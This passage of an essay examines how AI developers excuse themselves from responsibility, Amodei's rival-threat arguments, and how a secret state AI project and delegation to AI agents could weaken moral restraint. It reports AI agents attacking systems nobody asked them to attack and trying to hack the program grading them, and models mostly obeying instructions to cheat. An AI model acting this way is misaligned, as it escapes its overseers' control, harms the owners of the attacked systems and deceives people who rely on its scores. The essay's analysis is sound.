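The people who design the most advanced AI systems may be as hard to replace as Andrei Sakharov was. A government that wanted to build such systems in secret would need some of these people, and anyone who took the job would probably break the law by talking about it. Most insiders' accounts of earlier secret programs appeared after the insiders had left the program, and sometimes the country. The evidence on how AI researchers judge their own work therefore comes from companies and other open organizations. Any claim about how secrecy would affect their judgment is an inference from that evidence and the earlier cases.

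### What AI developers say about responsibility

Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, report 57 interviews with AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. Thirteen of the 44 participants were interviewed in both years. Anthis recruited them from the attendance lists of online events about AI. Half lived in the United States, and the most common jobs were manager, data scientist and researcher.

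Most participants agreed that AI was already having large effects on society, but they had trouble saying who was responsible for the bad ones. A man who sold customer service software said that people were building "bits on bits on bits on bits," so nobody was fully accountable. Another participant said that AI had no moral component, since a government could use it to track dissidents and others could use it to monitor whales. Participants most often held the data responsible. They consistently thought that other people or institutions should decide between conflicting goals.

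Blaming the data is only partly right. A system trained on biased records will often reproduce the bias whatever its developers intend, but developers choose and prepare those records. One developer told his peers that they could not "blindly close our eyes" to this. Another participant, called Erik in the study, stopped his company from taking on a government project to automate scholarship decisions at a university and tried to talk the officials out of the idea.

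Few of these people resemble the researchers whom a secret state project would recruit, and they spoke before AI systems could do much work on their own. An older study has similar limits but a more useful method. *Not in my AI* (Nichol, Halley and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with 40 American developers of health care AI, recruited in 2019 and 2020. The interviewers asked about benefits, harms and regulation, but not directly about who was responsible for preventing harm. Some developers volunteered reasons why they were not responsible, or why the harm was small. Seven of these reasons roughly match mechanisms on Bandura's list.

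| What developers said | Closest mechanism |
|---|---|
| AI does no more harm in health care than elsewhere | Advantageous comparison |
| Current medical practice is worse | Advantageous comparison |
| The benefits justify the risks | Moral justification |
| The risk is real, but my product doesn't have it | Distortion of consequences |
| The doctor makes the decision, not the software | Displacement of responsibility |
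| Harm comes from how people use the product | Displacement of responsibility |
| Regulation will prevent the harm | Displacement of responsibility |

Other developers accepted responsibility, and there was almost no overlap between the two groups. One of them described a program for judging insurance claims. Whoever tunes it decides whether it will tend to deny valid claims or pay invalid ones. Managers often don't understand this setting, so the developer would tune the program to lean toward paying. Nichol and colleagues say they are not claiming that Bandura's mechanism was at work in anyone they interviewed. Some of the reasons in the table may be true of particular products.

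The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) describes a different obstacle. It announces a study based on in-depth interviews with an unstated number of engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research. The engineers readily identified risks and could name safeguards they wanted, but lacked the authority or support to introduce them, which the research team calls "ethical awareness without ethical agency." Alessia Vlasceanu, who led the study, said the engineers worked in organizations where "raising concerns costs you professionally."

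If that is accurate, these engineers resemble the Los Alamos scientists who thought the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Their self-sanctions may be working, while the organization keeps them from acting. But people also say "I had no authority" to excuse themselves, and it is hard to tell from an interview whether they are describing a real constraint or making an excuse. It would help to know what engineers do once promotion gives them the authority they said they lacked.

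*Excuses, excuses* (2025), an article from Maastricht University, makes an argument about such studies but presents no new data. It says that companies treat AI developers as central to the business but marginal as moral agents, and it examines the excuses that arise when so many people contribute to a product that nobody seems accountable. It calls this situation morally unjustifiable. It also finds evidence that developers feel responsible for more than their assigned role, but have no strong professional community that could scrutinize their choices. A classified project would make this problem worse, since its staff could not describe their choices to any outsider.

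Like Louis Fieser's excuses for napalm, these excuses come from the distance between the person who makes something and the person it harms, and none of these depends on a foreign rival.

### Four statements that cite a rival

The rival-threat narrative is easier to find in public arguments about whether to build advanced AI at all. Three of the four statements below come from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Those three show how one executive argued over eleven months and are weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe.

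In January 2026, according to Semafor, Amodei published a 19,000-word essay arguing that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies, yet carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. This argument assumes the first claim, that the rival is building AI. It relies mainly on the second, that it would be worse if only the rival had AI, because autocratic states might use it for repression. People can at least check how a government already treats its citizens. "Must" comes close to the fourth claim, that the rival leaves no choice, but the call for care implies that democracies can choose how to proceed. The third claim, that the technology will exist whatever the speaker does, plays no obvious part in the argument.

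The third claim appears in September, when Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers." This combines the second and third claims. It is unclear who would be refraining from building it. In his next essay, Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Suppose one American company leads the next by three months and the best Chinese developer by nine. If the leader closed down, the second American company would still be six months ahead of China. The argument therefore supports AI development by democracies as a group much better than development by any one company.

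Amodei makes a separate argument for his own company, which he calls the "Race to the Top." He says that if a leading developer shows that careful practices are possible, its competitors will copy them to attract staff and customers, making AI safer than if the company had never existed. This nearly reverses the usual third claim, because he accepts that many others can build AI but takes responsibility for changing how they do it, instead of denying that he makes a difference. The argument could be wrong, and one test is whether competitors did copy the practices. His evidence is that other companies become interested in a practice once recruits cite it as their reason for turning those companies down.

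The fullest statement came at the end of November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable." He gave three reasons: "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first," the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. The first reason repeats the second claim, while "infeasible" suggests both the third and fourth claims. But he added in parentheses that "we would stop" if Anthropic ever came to believe AI could not be built safely.

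Amodei has said in advance what would make Anthropic stop, which few weapons scientists did, and later readers can hold him to it. Taken literally, his safety condition means that Anthropic would stop if its leaders no longer believed AI could be safe, even if an authoritarian state were about to build AI first. The revision test would be less useful if the rival threat disappeared, because he would still have the benefits of AI as a reason to continue. The condition also depends on what the company's leaders believe, and they have strong reasons to go on believing that AI can be safe. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, with hardly any argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

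The fourth statement comes from critics of that essay. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, written for the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, Lifland (2026) wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States tries very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. Lifland would have development resume only if the talks fail and the Chinese leadership seems determined to race, and then "as slowly as possible without losing to China."

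So even people who want a pause accept the second claim. But Lifland thinks the fourth has to be established. He would not say that the rival had left no choice until someone had offered to negotiate with it. His version is the most demanding of the four, and it would be the hardest to apply inside a secret project, whose staff might never learn whether anyone had negotiated. It was also the easiest to write, because forecasters don't have to give up a product to follow it.

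### A delayed training run and its critics

Amodei's November essay also announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from a very large amount of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend, and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a spy could steal. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. But *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) had reported in September that the company stopped some training earlier in response to attacks by AI agents.

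An action with a known date that involves a sacrifice is better evidence of moral engagement than an essay. If the American lead over Chinese models is 6 to 12 months, Anthropic's six-week delay is between 12% and 23% of that lead, and competing American companies are even closer. Someone who used the rival only as an excuse could easily have argued against waiting. However, the delay doesn't show that Amodei or his staff have weighed the whole enterprise, because in Bandura's terms it concerns the execution, not the mission. Anthropic chose the length of the delay itself and is still building the next model. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

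Other critics had attacked the mission twelve days before the delay became public, in *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which appeared on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. It says that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could concentrate power and escape human control, "yet races to build it ..." It accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public while quietly weakening its safety pledges. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, says in its press release *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it joined the coalition of signers. Its newsletter says that it led the effort, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, count more than 1,000 signers by 24 November.

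The statement ends by rejecting a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good," which amounts to an accusation of moral justification, though it doesn't use the term. The accusation is somewhat plausible because the company also had a large financial interest in continuing. Its share sale raised more than $81 billion, which would be a reason to build AI with or without a Chinese competitor. But the company's stated reason could still be true, and warning about a danger while working on it is not always hypocritical, as Sakharov's campaign against atmospheric tests shows. Some signers also founded or run other AI companies, so they had interests of their own.

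Neither side's text shows what Anthropic's researchers feel about their work, but both texts were public. Anyone could compare the company's reasons with its conduct and sign a protest, which its employees could read. People on a classified project would have much less of this outside scrutiny.

### What a classified project would change

*Moral justification* would probably become narrower and harder to correct in a secret project. Two of Amodei's three reasons for building AI, its benefits and the possibility of making it safe, have nothing to do with a rival. A secret project would hide its work from the doctors who might use it, so it could promise cures for diseases less convincingly, and national defense would have to justify more of the work. Researchers in open companies can use published Chinese models and estimate how far behind those models are. A secret project's most important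 rival might be another secret project, which its staff would hear about only from officials, just as Soviet officials told scientists at Biopreparat about an American program that had already ended.

The same ignorance would affect *advantageous comparison*. A researcher who cannot observe the rival's system can imagine it as badly controlled and as cruelly used as he needs it to be. Researchers on a state project could also compare it with private companies that race for profit. The project might be more careful than the companies, but its accidents would be secret, so an employee with access to only one part of it could not compare its safety record with theirs.

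AI researchers hardly need *euphemistic labeling* in the ordinary sense, because their technical terms already don't bring harm to mind. Amodei writes about "capabilities," which covers both translating a poem and breaking into a hospital's network. The word is abstract because the systems are general, not because anyone chose it to hide deaths, as strategists chose "collateral damage." It may still have some of the same effect on people who use it all day. A classified project would add cover names, and, more importantly, its staff would seldom hear outsiders describe the work in plainer language. Such language was part of what Carol Cohn lost among the nuclear strategists.

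Through *displacement of responsibility*, researchers on a state project could attribute decisions to a much more legitimate authority than a corporate manager. The health care developers said that doctors made the decisions. In a state project, officers and elected leaders would make them, and in a democracy they have a right to decide questions of defense. An AI policy specialist in Anthis's study said his job was to set out competing goals for others to choose between, and added, "We will not be holding either choice against you." That is a reasonable thing to tell a client who is accountable to someone. But voters cannot hold a government to account for a project they don't know about, so the public's authority over a secret project would be partly fictional, as it was when Edward Teller invoked it in 1945.

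Compartmentation would encourage *diffusion of responsibility* by adding official limits to an already confusing division of labor. Hagendorff (2020), in *AI virtues*, argues that the complexity of AI systems spreads responsibility so widely that people can detach themselves from moral obligations. In a secret project, a person who tried to find out how his part fitted into the whole would also be breaking the rules. The excuse that someone else would do the work, however, would be less true there, especially of senior researchers. Brookings notes that some people have resigned from AI laboratories because they had too little influence, and that others will take their places. Replacing someone on a classified project takes longer, because the newcomer needs a clearance as well as the skills.

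Secrecy would make *distortion of consequences* easier even for people who wanted to see clearly. The gravest harms that people fear from advanced AI are uncertain and lie in the future, and one participant in Anthis's study said that when he hears words like "catastrophic" he switches off completely. Division of labor makes uncertain harms look smaller than they are. Suppose that ten teams each work on a part with an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster. Each team may think its own risk tolerable, but the chance that at least one part causes a disaster is

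1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%.

Only someone who sees all ten parts can notice this. Open companies also learn from one another's accidents. Amodei wrote in September about an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. He said every leading company should act as if the incident had happened to it. In a compartmented project, the team in the next building might not know about a similar incident.

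*Attribution of blame* to a rival would depend on diplomacy that the staff could not follow. Whether the rival has left no choice depends partly on whether anyone has offered it an agreement. The American and Chinese governments have some contact about AI, since Amodei's November essay mentions a hotline between them for reporting AI incidents. But a government can hardly report an accident in a project it denies having, or offer to give that project up. Secrecy would therefore rule out some alternatives, and the staff could then truthfully say that few existed.

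*Dehumanization* would probably change least at first. Amodei's essays criticize authoritarian governments and do not disparage the people who live under them. An uncontrolled AI might also harm the researchers and their families, which makes it difficult to regard its victims as less human. That could change if the client wanted the system to choose targets or monitor a population. Researchers would then work with records of particular people whom their government regarded as enemies, and might know them only as data.

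These predictions assume a project much like the earlier weapons programs. Some of the effects would be weaker if the government brought in independent inspectors, set up an ethics board with security clearance or gave staff regular access to the raw intelligence about the rival. The Manchester researchers' findings are a reason not to rely on the paperwork for such safeguards. They found what they call "compliance theatre," in which organizations signal ethical commitment without consistently practicing it, and secrecy would keep outsiders from noticing the difference.

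### Handing the research to AI agents

A secret AI project would also differ from earlier weapons programs in that its product could do much of the work. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that within four years AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Researchers who hand tasks to AI agents can share responsibility with the agents as well as with colleagues.

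Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested how delegation affects honesty in 13 experiments across four main studies. In the first, 597 people saw ten rolls of a die and earned 1 to 6 cents for each, depending on the number reported. Some made the reports themselves, and 95% of those were honest. Others had to leave the reports to a machine. When they specified the number to report for each roll, about 75% were honest. The share fell to about 50% when they chose example data to train the machine, and to about 15% when they set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit." A second study, in which people could choose whether to delegate, had almost the same results.

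The figure for the dial should be read with care, because only one of its seven settings counted as honest, and people choosing at random would have picked it 14% of the time. But the main findings held when the researchers analyzed the reported numbers instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?*, Rahwan explains the pattern as a kind of plausible deniability, like telling someone to minimize the tax on a form and ignoring how they do it, instead of telling them exactly how to lie.

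The vagueness of the instruction may matter more than whether a machine receives it. When 390 people wrote instructions for the die-roll task in ordinary language, there was no clear evidence that they asked machines to cheat more often than they asked other people to. In a similar experiment about declaring income for tax, people who instructed machines meant them to declare 82.9% of the income on average, compared with 85.0% for people who instructed humans. A superior who gives human subordinates a vague goal may therefore get much of the same comfort.

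The experiments also provide more evidence about people's behavior than about their consciences. Köbis and colleagues asked participants about their moral emotions and found no clear pattern, so it is uncertain whether people who delegated felt less responsible or only saw a safer way to cheat. Misreporting a die roll for a few cents is also very different from building a dangerous system.

Still, researchers can use AI agents much like the dial, by setting a goal and leaving the method open. Someone might tell a group of agents to raise a model's score on a test and not ask how they did it. If the agents broke into another system to get the score, he could say that he never asked for that. After the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, he could not sincerely say that nobody could have foreseen it. Köbis assigns responsibility for a machine's misconduct to the user who encourages it,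 the developer who left out safeguards, and the design that permits vague orders. At an ordinary business, the users, developers and designers are usually different people, who can blame one another. The staff of an AI project might fill all three roles, which should make it harder for them to shift the blame.

Humans and machines differed most clearly in how often they obeyed instructions to cheat as much as possible. People complied with only about 25% to 40% of these instructions, even though refusing cost them money. AI models complied with about 60% in the tax experiment and 95% in the die-roll experiment. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may refuse more or less often. An explicit prohibition at the end of the user's instructions prevented cheating best, but a user who wants the machine to cheat has no reason to add one.

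Secret weapons programs have depended on people who could refuse to take part. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, and Vladimir Pasechnik told the British about Biopreparat. A project that gave most of its work to AI agents would need fewer people, and its managers would decide how readily the agents refused.
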